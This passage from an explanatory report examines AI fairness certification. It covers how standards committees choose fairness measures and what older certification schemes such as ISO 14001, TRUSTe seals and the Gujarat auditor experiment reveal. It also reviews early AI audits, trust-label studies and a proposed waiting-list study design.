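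Even a large committee of specialists can lack the right knowledge. Davenport says in his slides on JTC 21's work that the committee did not standardise the AI Act's permission to use sensitive data to counter bias because the permission is not a requirement and the committee lacked specific knowledge of the subject. He asks how anyone could standardise a phrase like "strictly necessary", a question on which an equality lawyer could have helped more than another engineer.

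### The case for expertise and the case for representation

The best reason to have experts write criteria is that a technical mistake can make a criterion useless. In its 2020 table, the German group gave the top grade for a combination of fairness measures that, when base rates differ, only a model no better than chance can satisfy. A panel of job applicants would probably have missed this problem. Companies also know what data they hold and what a test costs. The Commission argues that standards need this knowledge, and it opposes applying its own conflict-of-interest rules to standards committees because the rules would exclude the firms that build AI systems.

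The case for representation starts from the fact that the choice of fairness measure affects who is harmed by errors. In the earlier lending example, requiring equal selection rates moved 15 loans from repayers in group A to defaulters in group B. Expertise in calculating this result does not make someone better at judging whether the exchange is just.

Laypeople may also decide differently from experts. In an experiment published in 2019, Megha Srivastava, Hoda Heidari and Andreas Krause asked online workers which of two algorithms was more discriminatory. Equal selection rates matched most people's answers better than more complex measures, for predicting both crime and skin cancer. Chouldechova, a fairness expert, considers equal selection hard to justify for predicting crime. The participants were not defendants or patients, and they might have changed their minds after a longer discussion,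 so this is only indirect evidence of what affected people want. It is still a reason to ask affected people before assuming that experts would choose the same measure.

Delegating decisions to experts is not undemocratic in itself. *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance* cites central banks as a precedent, but objects that companies dominate standards bodies and that taking part often costs too much. The law usually sets a central bank's goal, however, such as stable prices, and the bank's experts decide how to reach it. The AI Act sets no such goal for fairness, so the standards committee has to choose part of the goal as well as the means.

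Adding seats for affected people would not fully solve the problem of representation. Applicants have different interests, and one representative can't speak for both the people who gain from a measure and the people who lose. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) attributes limited representation partly to the long and highly technical drafting process. Someone who attends for years at a company's expense will usually have more influence than a volunteer who attends two meetings.

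Dividing the work would answer many of these objections. Experts could draft several workable criteria, run them on the same example data and publish who gains and who loses under each. A body with a public mandate, advised by paid representatives of the affected groups, would then choose the measure and the limit. Academics quoted in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* propose a similar "twin track", in which the Commission would preside over the drafting of standards for digital laws. They think the present system works well for making products compatible and for setting minimum levels of health and safety.

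A division of this kind would need new powers or procedures, but committees could keep better records without either. They could publish their members' employers, their consultants' clients, the measures they rejected and any minority view. The European Ombudsman also called for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). If JTC 21 had to publish a dissent in favour of equal true positive rates, a company that followed the standard could still report those rates alongside the required measure, and a rejected applicant's lawyer would know to ask for them.

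## What older certification schemes did to the firms that joined them

Even good criteria achieve little if a firm can earn a certificate without changing what it does. Researchers have studied this problem for decades in older schemes for quality management, the environment, working conditions and online privacy. Certified firms often perform somewhat better than others, but it is usually hard to tell how much of the difference the certificate caused. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment on auditors, rather than certificates, at polluting factories in India. When factories chose and paid their own auditors, many reports were false. Reports were far more accurate when the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and had their work checked.

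### Improvement, signalling or show

A firm may improve its practices to earn a certificate. It may already have good practices and want to prove it. Or it may want the certificate for appearances and carry on as before.

According to the signalling argument, certification helps buyers who can't easily judge quality themselves. A firm that sells hiring software knows how carefully it tested its model, but an employer choosing between two products can't easily find out. In a 1970 paper about used cars, the economist George Akerlof showed that such ignorance can drive good products off the market, because buyers who can't recognise quality won't pay extra for it. *AI Certification* similarly argues that certifying AI narrows the gap between what developers know and what everyone else knows, and so rewards ethical practice. Certification can do this even if no firm changes its behaviour, provided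 that good firms are more likely than bad ones to get the certificate. Once buyers prefer certified products, other firms also have a reason to improve.

Certification for show is a form of decoupling, which the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described in 1977. They argued that organisations adopt many formal policies because society expects them to, whether or not the policies help with the work. If a policy would interfere with the work, the organisation keeps it separate from daily practice and avoids close inspection. An AI firm could write a bias policy, appoint a manager to oversee it and file minutes of every review, while its engineers release models without reading the policy or the minutes.

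Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell later described another kind of decoupling, in which an organisation follows its policy faithfully but the policy doesn't serve its purpose. The hiring firm in the ISO/IEC 42001 example could calculate its combined impact ratio every quarter and never discover that its engineering model disadvantages women. *AI Certification* warns designers of certification schemes about both problems. Unannounced inspections may expose a firm that ignores its policy, but they won't help if the policy is ineffective.

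To tell the three explanations apart, researchers need to observe firms before and after certification:

| Explanation | Certified firms before certification | Certified firms afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement | No better than similar firms | Better |
| Signalling | Already better | Still better, by about the same margin |
| Show | No better | No better |

A comparison made only afterwards can't separate improvement from signalling, because certified firms would look better in both cases. A common solution is to compare changes:

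estimated effect = change at certified firms − change at similar uncertified firms

Suppose the gap between men's and women's true positive rates falls from 10 percentage points to 6 at firms that get a certificate, and from 10 to 9 at similar firms that don't. The estimated effect of certification is −4 − (−1) = −3 points. This estimate can still be biased, because firms choose whether to apply. A new chief executive who cares about discrimination might apply for a certificate and also have the model fixed, in which case the model would have improved without the certificate. Random assignment would remove this bias, but firms can't be forced to join a voluntary scheme.

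### Quality and environmental management

The closest precedents for ISO/IEC 42001 are ISO 9001, for quality, and ISO 14001, for the environment. A factory with an ISO 14001 certificate has to set environmental objectives and pursue them, but the standard puts no limit on its emissions.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 California companies. Firms that adopted ISO 9001 were much less likely to go out of business than similar firms that did not. Among the survivors, sales, employment and average pay grew faster at the adopters. Adopters' injury rates also fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

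Owners and employees therefore seem to do well at certified firms. It is less clear whether customers get better products, because many large buyers require their suppliers to hold ISO 9001, and a firm might grow only because it can now bid for their contracts. The small change in injuries may be more relevant to AI. ISO 9001 is not a safety standard, and better general management apparently did little to reduce injuries, which are outside the standard's main purpose. ISO/IEC 42001 would probably do just as little for fairness at an AI firm that leaves fairness out of its objectives.

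The evidence on ISO 14001 bears more directly on harm to outsiders. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with weak swords*, studied more than 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones did, even after the researchers controlled for past emissions and legal compliance and tried to correct for facilities choosing whether to join. This favours the view that certification led to improvement rather than only signalling which facilities were already cleaner, since a facility that started out cleaner would not necessarily have cut its emissions faster.

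A related study of about 3,700 facilities found that joining ISO 14001 also improved compliance with government regulations. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash compare the scheme to a club whose members share a good reputation that outsiders can't use. The value of that reputation gives members a reason to make an effort, even though ISO 14001 has weak monitoring and sanctions. But these facilities already had to obey environmental law, so the studies show only what a certificate may add to regulation.

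*Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) found no significant overall difference in environmental performance between certified and uncertified facilities. Certified facilities that implemented the standard well performed better than their uncertified counterparts, but those that implemented it poorly did not. All certified facilities could display the same certificate, so a customer could not have used it to find the cleaner ones.

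The two sets of findings are compatible. If half of all certified facilities cut their emissions by 10% and the other half did nothing, the average cut would be 5%, which a large study might detect and a smaller one might miss. The link with implementation does not prove that following the standard reduced pollution, because a well-run factory may implement ISO 14001 thoroughly and also have low emissions for other reasons, such as newer equipment.

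The effect of certification may also depend on a firm's size. In *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance*, Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2019) examined toxic releases by American makers of transport equipment. They used a statistical method meant to separate the effect of certification from firms' reasons for seeking it, and concluded that governments might usefully encourage large firms to adopt the standard. This finding offers limited guidance on how certification would affect a start-up with ten employees.

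Case studies give a better idea of how decoupling happens. Boiral (2007) visited nine organisations with ISO 14001 certificates and found a gap between what managers said about the system and how people behaved. Each organisation had also interpreted and reshaped the standard to suit its own aims and constraints, so they had not become alike. Nine cases can't establish how common this gap is, but they suggest that an auditor who mainly interviews managers and reads their documents could easily miss it.

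### Websites with privacy seals

A certificate can also attract the wrong applicants, a problem economists call adverse selection. In the 2000s, websites displayed privacy seals from certifiers such as TRUSTe and BBBOnLine to reassure visitors. Dishonest sites had a lot to gain from a seal, and they could get one as easily as honest sites if the certifier did not check carefully.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested for it on about half a million popular websites. His data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software gave a different email address to each site's registration form and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs a site offered on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. The results for the two seals were:

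| Seal | Sites with the seal | Untrustworthy sites among them | Untrustworthy share of sites without the seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 (5.4%) | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine | 287 | 3 (1.0%) | 2.5% |

A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if

Pr(seal | trustworthy site) > Pr(seal | untrustworthy site).

About 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew these figures should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

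TRUSTe relied largely on what applicants said about themselves. BBBOnLine required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. These stricter requirements may explain BBBOnLine's better result, but the evidence is weak because it rests on three bad sites and the difference was not statistically significant. Among sites with registration forms or downloads, the estimate for BBBOnLine was in the opposite direction, though also not significant. Strictness also had drawbacks. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants, had issued only 631 privacy certificates, and later closed the programme to new applicants.

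TRUSTe's members also seem to have changed over time. None of its 28 certified sites in January 1998 were untrustworthy by Edelman's measure, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. (This is lower than the 5.4% above, probably because it includes less popular sites.) He had no records of the sites' earlier behavior, so he assumed they had always behaved as they did when he tested them. The trend therefore shows that worse sites joined later, not that members became worse after joining. Respectable early members may have given the seal a reputation that later applicants could exploit.

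TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. It also said that one of the four bad sites Edelman had named was on its member list by mistake and had never held a seal. Some of this criticism is fair, because SiteAdvisor tested for junk mail and unwanted software, while TRUSTe mostly checked whether a site disclosed its privacy practices and followed them. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as he disclosed.

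Even if TRUSTe did make every applicant improve, its members could still have been worse than other sites. For instance, 8% of them might have been untrustworthy before they applied and 5.4% afterwards. Edelman's comparison can't rule this out, because it measures how useful the seal was to visitors, not how it changed the sites. But TRUSTe's enforcement looks weak. According to Edelman, it had revoked only two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 led it to require a change from a member. The Federal Trade Commission later took action against TRUSTe over missed annual re-certifications, which also suggests weak enforcement.

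### The Ali Enterprises fire

A bad audit can leave deadly hazards in place. In August 2012 the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi obtained a certificate under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that includes health and safety. On 11 September a fire there killed more than 250 people, many of them trapped by barred windows and locked exits.

The Italian certifier RINA had issued the certificate after a local contractor inspected the factory. In 2020 a Pakistani court convicted two men of deliberately setting the fire. But arson does not explain why so many workers could not get out, and a safety inspection should have covered the exits.

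This single case can't show how often SA8000 audits fail, but it does show that a certifier can miss or ignore a danger that anyone walking through the building could have seen. Assessing a hiring tool is harder, because unfairness in a model isn't visible the way a locked door is. The case also raises the question of whom auditors work for, because under SA8000, as under most schemes, the certifier's customer is the firm it audits.

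### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, to test what happens when auditors no longer depend on the firms they audit (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had needed a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visited each plant three times a year, measured pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

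The system had strong safeguards on paper, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and fresh approval every two years, and could audit at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed a false report. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

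The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A common fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
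4. In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system, which the plants' auditors had not expected. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the pollution the plants were actually releasing.

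Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles in chimney gas, but the rechecks found that only 41% did. Auditors tended to report figures just below the limit, where a plant would pass without looking suspiciously clean.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
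| Rechecked particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of reported over rechecked compliance, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but readings still clustered just below the particle limit, which shows that some false reporting continued.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when they worked under the new rules. Their staff and equipment had not changed, so the incentives must explain most of the difference, rather than more honest auditors volunteering for the new system.

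Plants under the new system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14, although they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

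The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. This is consistent with the fall in pollution, because a plant can pollute much less and still exceed the limit. For one common measure of organic pollution in water, the limit was 30 milligrams per litre, but the average reading on recheck was 191 at plants whose waste water received no further treatment. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations there would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the limit itself, but most such plants would still be far over it.

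The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, probably because they were the most likely to be punished once reports were accurate. When the regulator acted against plants that exceeded a limit by less than half, it ordered or threatened closure, or cut off utilities, in fewer than 10% of cases. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the parts of the new system as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Higher pay alone would probably have achieved little, since an auditor could have kept the extra money and still invented the readings. They tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300. The experiment lasted only two years, and in a permanent system the colleges doing the rechecks might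 start to collude with auditors.

The findings matter well beyond pollution. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor. Three former chairmen of the SEC, the American financial regulator, once supported requiring companies to rotate their auditors, but Congress did not adopt the requirement. Gujarat's three-year limit suggests that rotation would not have been enough, since each new auditor still wants to be hired by the next client.

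### How far the lessons apply to AI

Kira Matus and Michael Veale have looked to sustainability certification for lessons about certifying machine learning. The comparison makes sense because buyers can't tell from a shirt how the factory treated its workers, just as they can't tell from a ranked list of applicants how a model treats women. But several differences affect what AI certifiers can borrow.

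In Gujarat, the law fixed the pollutants and the limits, so a recheck could show that an auditor's report was false. The same method would work for AI wherever a scheme fixes the measure in advance. New York City prescribes the impact ratio, so a second auditor could recalculate it from the same records and catch invented or careless figures. A regulator could also look for a suspicious cluster of ratios just above 0.8, like the cluster of readings just below the particle limit in Gujarat. Rechecking could be easier for AI, because a developer can store a model and its test data and repeat the test, whereas a factory's smoke changes from day to day.

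A recheck by an independent auditor is much less useful if the applicant chooses the fairness measure, because the applicant can pick one that makes the model look fair. In the AI Verify example, a second auditor would only confirm the small gap in negative predictive value.

Models also change faster than most factories. Experts in other sectors told CDEI that a product made of many software components is hard to certify because it keeps changing, and that more detailed certificates tend to stay valid for less time. They suggested assessing the whole system instead of concentrating on individual metrics. Certificates would then last longer, but fairness certification could return to vague judgements about good management. Unannounced tests of the version in use would be a better safeguard, and closer to what worked in Gujarat.

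Gujarat's way of assigning auditors would be harder to copy in voluntary AI certification. Its audits were compulsory, so a plant could not refuse the auditor it drew by lot. A firm seeking a voluntary AI certificate can go to another certifier or scheme if it expects a strict assessment. A scheme owner could still pool the fees and assign certifiers by lot, but it might lose applicants to rivals that let them choose. Governments could prevent this where the law requires an audit. New York City has such a law, but it lets the employer or vendor choose the auditor.

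Voluntary certifiers also have weaker sanctions. They can only withdraw a certificate, while Gujarat's regulator could have a plant's electricity cut off. CDEI reports that some firms join voluntary schemes because of their values or their brand and that moderately interested firms need a commercial reason, while the least interested may need binding rules. It adds that some sustainability labels failed because consumers did not recognise them. Accidents are extremely rare in fields such as aerospace and nuclear power, where the law imposes safety requirements. CDEI suggests that voluntary certificates for fairness could work alongside binding rules on safety. The results for ISO 14001 give this idea some support, but they come from facilities that the law already regulated for pollution, the same harm that the certificate addressed.

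The signalling argument has another weakness for many AI systems. Someone who buys a bad used car suffers the loss and will pay for reliable information next time. An employer who buys an unfair hiring tool may lose some good candidates or face a lawsuit, but most of the harm falls on the rejected applicants, who did not choose the tool. Even an honest certificate would help them only if employers had a reason to prefer certified tools.

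## What is known about the effects of AI certification so far

There is very little evidence on whether certifying an AI system makes it treat people more fairly. Researchers and standards bodies have observed a few organisations going through an AI audit or a trial certification, and their accounts mostly describe changes in documents, roles and awareness. In other studies, a label often made people trust an AI system more, but these studies can't show whether the system deserves that trust.

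### Four kinds of effect

Suppose a firm that sells hiring software applies for a certificate. Certification could have an effect on at least four things:

| Outcome | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Uptake | The firm obtains the certificate |
| Documents and roles | The firm puts a manager in charge of bias and writes a testing procedure |
| The system | The gap between men's and women's true positive rates falls from 10 percentage points to 4 |
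| Affected people | More suitable women get interviews and jobs |

Any of these can happen without the one below it. For example, the firm may fix its model while recruiters keep overruling the model's recommendations of women. Counts of certificates or new policies are therefore weak evidence about what happens to applicants.

### Many tools, few marks and fewer counts

The OECD keeps an online catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. In *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools*, Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026) analysed all 938 entries listed on 17 July 2025. Only 24 of them, less than 3%, were trust or quality marks.

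Most of these marks focus on validating a finished system or monitoring it in use. Few cover design or data collection. Papademas and colleagues object that a developer who discovers biased data at the end may find it too late or too expensive to fix. The objection is fair, but late checks also have an advantage, because assessors can measure a system's error rates only after it is built. The catalogue's categories don't show whether assessors measure those rates or only read the developer's test reports.

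The marks are aimed mainly at data scientists, developers and business leaders, and rarely at policymakers. Papademas and colleagues conclude that companies use marks to police themselves, but their data don't establish this, because a mark aimed at developers can still require an independent assessor. They also used the OECD's classifications without rechecking them.

The mapping counts each mark once, whether it has many holders or none. Uptake is hard to compare across schemes because the published figures cover assessors for IEEE CertifAIEd, tested applications for Singapore's sandbox and certified organisations for ISO/IEC 42001. India's fairness standard has no known certificates, and the OECD lists no use cases for Germany's MISSION KI standard.

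Uptake may be low partly because few buyers ask for certificates. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) names a "limited demand signal" as one of the main obstacles. The institute, part of the University of Toronto, set up a working group with the World Economic Forum and the Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit that certifies AI systems. The group spent more than a year interviewing academics, AI developers and start-ups that sell governance software.

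One account of AI certification describes a market that has trouble starting. Certifiers have to pay for methods and training, and applicants have to pay for better records, but neither will invest much until they expect enough demand. The group behind this account wants governments to require certificates for high-risk uses and to favour certified systems when they buy AI. Insurers might also create demand. The reinsurer Munich Re, for example, covers some losses from AI that performs badly, and relies on a separate validation service to do so.

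These are informed opinions, but the group did not count certificates or measure their effects. Some contributors came from Ernst & Young (EY) and Eticas, which sell audits or auditing software, so they had a commercial reason to want governments to create demand. The group's diagnosis does fit CDEI's finding that some firms join voluntary schemes only for a commercial reason.

### The AstraZeneca audit

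AstraZeneca, a pharmaceutical company with more than 76,000 employees, published ethics principles for AI in November 2020. About a year later, an outside firm audited how far the company had adopted them. The audit did not lead to a certificate, but it is one of the few that researchers have observed first-hand.

Mökander and Floridi observed the company for 12 months for *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022), joining weekly meetings, reading working documents and interviewing 18 people. The audit itself took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours. The auditors reviewed the company's governance and looked at selected projects in more depth, using interviews and samples of documents. They did not examine source code, datasets or model outputs.

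During this period, AstraZeneca wrote a compliance document that broke each principle into more specific commitments, and an online playbook for developers. It also set up a board to review high-risk uses and an internal advisory service. But these were parallel initiatives, so they can't be credited to the audit. Mökander and Floridi do attribute two other changes to it: managers discussed the principles with their teams because they knew auditors were coming, and business areas developed ways to show that they followed the principles. Some staff worried that preparing for the audit was taking up too much of their effort. While the audit was under way, people in some parts of the company had still never heard of the compliance document.

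The auditors also had trouble finding AstraZeneca's AI systems because the company had no complete inventory of them. They relied on the business areas to identify projects for closer review, so those areas could put forward their best work. One manager insisted that their team had no AI projects, only large-scale analytics with standard statistical techniques. For systems bought from other companies, neither AstraZeneca nor the auditors could fully see the training data. Mökander and Floridi warn that a company might outsource its most sensitive projects if it holds purchased systems to looser requirements.

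AstraZeneca's principles commit it to treating people fairly in the "outcome distribution" of its AI systems. Checking this would require an auditor to examine outcomes, which nobody did. Mökander and Floridi acknowledge that they described the difficulties of auditing and did not measure its effects on AI systems. They defend process audits partly on the grounds that companies can allow them without handing over secret data. The paper discloses that AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship.

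### A Canadian lender before and after

The nearest thing to a before-and-after test of AI certification comes from the Standards Council of Canada's *AI accreditation pilot lessons learned report* (2024). The council tried out a draft of ISO/IEC 42001 on ATB Financial, a financial institution in Alberta, in three steps:

1. ATB completed the Canadian government's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which scores an algorithm on its intended use, its risks and the measures in place against them.
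2. EY turned the draft standard into specific controls and compared them with what ATB already did, and ATB improved its practices.
3. ATB went through an assessment against the draft and then repeated the government's impact assessment.

ATB's score for reducing risk rose, and ATB made impact assessments mandatory. The council does not say how much the score rose, and refers readers to a separate report available on request.

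Several things could explain the increase. The pilot had no comparison firm, so ATB might have improved anyway. The scoring tool and the standard also have similar criteria, so a firm that adds controls to satisfy ISO/IEC 42001 will probably score better even if its model makes exactly the same decisions as before. Finally, EY both assessed ATB and helped it improve, while a certifier normally may only assess, as the council points out. The increase may therefore have come from EY's help rather than from certification.

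The council reports that participants had to discuss what the draft meant by words as basic as "organization" and "bias". It also reports that ATB and EY both found it hardest to confirm that they had identified all of ATB's AI models, because some were in vendors' software or in departments that nobody thought of as using AI. AstraZeneca's auditors had a similar problem. An organisation can't test a model for bias if it doesn't know the model exists, so a complete inventory may be among the more useful things an auditor can ask for.

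In another part of the pilot, the Responsible AI Institute assessed one ATB system, which suggests to staff what to discuss next with a customer. The system received a provisional certificate, according to the institute's *Responsible AI Certification Scheme Successfully Piloted with SCC, ATB and FAIRLY AI*. Neither organisation reports that ATB changed the system as a result. The clearest change was to the scheme, where the institute removed or rewrote about five of roughly 100 questions.

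The institute was fairly close to the applicant, ATB, which was a member and had built its responsible-AI practice with the institute's support. The institute had also written the criteria, though it was not allowed to coach ATB during the assessment. Four people from EY and the institute contributed to both this pilot and the Schwartz Reisman report, so the two accounts are not independent. *Context-specific certification of AI systems*, a peer-reviewed case study of a pilot in the financial industry, also focuses on how certification works in practice and what makes it difficult.

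### A Swiss scheme that has not reached fairness

Some trials test the certifier's methods rather than the applicant's behaviour. At SAIA 2024, a symposium on AI assessment, Forster, Schilling and colleagues presented a scheme they were developing with the Swiss certifier CertX (*AI Assessment in Practice*). They had analysed 38 standards, laws and guidance documents and drawn up 139 objectives, with 260 ways for an applicant to show that it meets them through procedures, documents or technical tests.

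Forster and colleagues tried their certification methods on two image-recognition systems, one that classifies skin lesions and one that detects vehicles on construction sites. They present this as a demonstration of the scheme's effectiveness, but they don't report that either system improved. The trial is evidence that assessors can apply the same methods to quite different systems. It could not have shown any effect on fairness, because the scheme did not cover fairness yet, though Forster and colleagues planned to add it later.

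The scheme's software may be useful for research. It stores each version of a model and its data, and repeats the tests whenever either changes. If a developer installed it before applying for a certificate, researchers could see what the model did before and after.

### Labels and trust

Trust is a different matter from the four outcomes above, although it can influence uptake if customers come to prefer labelled systems.

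Scharowski, Benk and colleagues surveyed 302 people in Switzerland for *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023). Each participant chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison). For each use, they rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust the AI and how willing they would be to use it. They then learned about an existing Swiss label, which has 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and "fair user interaction", and repeated the ratings as if the AI had earned the label.

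| Average rating | Without the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49 | 58 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 53 | 61 |
| Trust, low stakes | 67 | 73 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 72 | 76 |

The label raised all four ratings, and had more effect when the stakes were high. Even so, people trusted a labelled AI in a high-stakes use less than an unlabelled one in a low-stakes use. Part of the increase may have come from the design of the survey. Everyone answered the same questions twice, with an introduction to the label in between, so some participants probably guessed what the researchers expected. No comparison group answered twice without seeing a label.

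Other results are mixed. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally made no difference to trust, except among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. One possible reason, discussed in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), is that labels work best for systems that seem moderately trustworthy and do little for those at either extreme. By contrast, *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026) reports three studies in which a simple label increased trust in AI and the intention to use it. People who had seen labelled systems also came to trust unlabelled ones less, so a careful developer without a label could lose customers to a careless one that has it.

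None of this is a problem if the label is accurate, but the Swiss survey didn't test that. It measured how persuasive the label was. The AI existed only as a short description, and participants would presumably have given the same ratings if the system behind it had discriminated against women. People can be wrong to believe a persuasive label. For example, untrustworthy websites were more likely than trustworthy ones to carry TRUSTe's privacy seal.

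The risk of unearned trust may be greatest for fairness. Scharowski and colleagues also interviewed 12 people about the label's criteria. Eleven said the security criteria covered what they had in mind, but only two said so of "fair user interaction", which requires equal treatment of users and forbids price discrimination based on their data. Most people who see a fairness label may therefore be trusting it for something nobody checked. Some interviewees worried that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust".

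Certification labels may make people less careful. In an experiment summarised by the website OwnYourAI, people about to use a certified system reported more trust on average than those about to use an uncertified one (3.53 against 3.19) and slightly less vigilance (3.67 against 3.87). The difference in vigilance is small, but it matters in a setting like hiring, where recruiters are supposed to notice the tool's mistakes.

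### A study that could settle the matter

A waiting list could supply the comparison group that the AstraZeneca study and the ATB pilot lacked. Suppose a scheme has more applicants than it can assess in a year, all of them firms that sell hiring tools. The researchers would

1. store a copy of every firm's model and measure its true positive rates, false positive rates and selection rates for men and women,
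2. choose half the firms at random to start certification now, while the rest wait a year,
3. measure all the models again at the end of the year, on the same test data, before the waiting firms start,
4. collect records from employers to see who got interviews and jobs.

This would avoid the self-selection that weakens studies of older schemes, without forcing any firm to join. If the researchers also recorded each firm's policies and staff, they could see whether firms that improved their paperwork also improved their models.

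The main obstacle is the number of firms. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ d²

firms, where d is the effect and s is the standard deviation of the changes from firm to firm. Suppose certification narrows the gap in true positive rates by 3 percentage points, and s is 6 points. Then n is 63, or 126 firms in total. An effect of 1 point would take about 565 firms in each group. With only 20 in each, the study could reliably detect nothing smaller than about 5 points. Low uptake therefore makes certification hard to study as well as limiting its reach.

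Managers at AstraZeneca began to act before the auditors arrived, and firms on the waiting list might do the same. The comparison group would then improve too, and the study would underestimate the effect of certification. The researchers should at least take the first measurements before any firm learns its starting date, and make the wait long enough that the last firms on the list have little reason to prepare.

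A cheaper option is to wait for a scheme to change its criteria. The American Marketing Association's *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do* (2026) describes such a change at eBay, which based its badge for sellers more on records such as shipping times and less on customer feedback. If an AI scheme introduced a maximum gap in true positive rates, researchers could compare certified firms above the new limit with those already below it. The firms above it would have to fix their models or lose the certificate. Some would probably leave the scheme, so researchers would need to keep measuring the models of firms that left.
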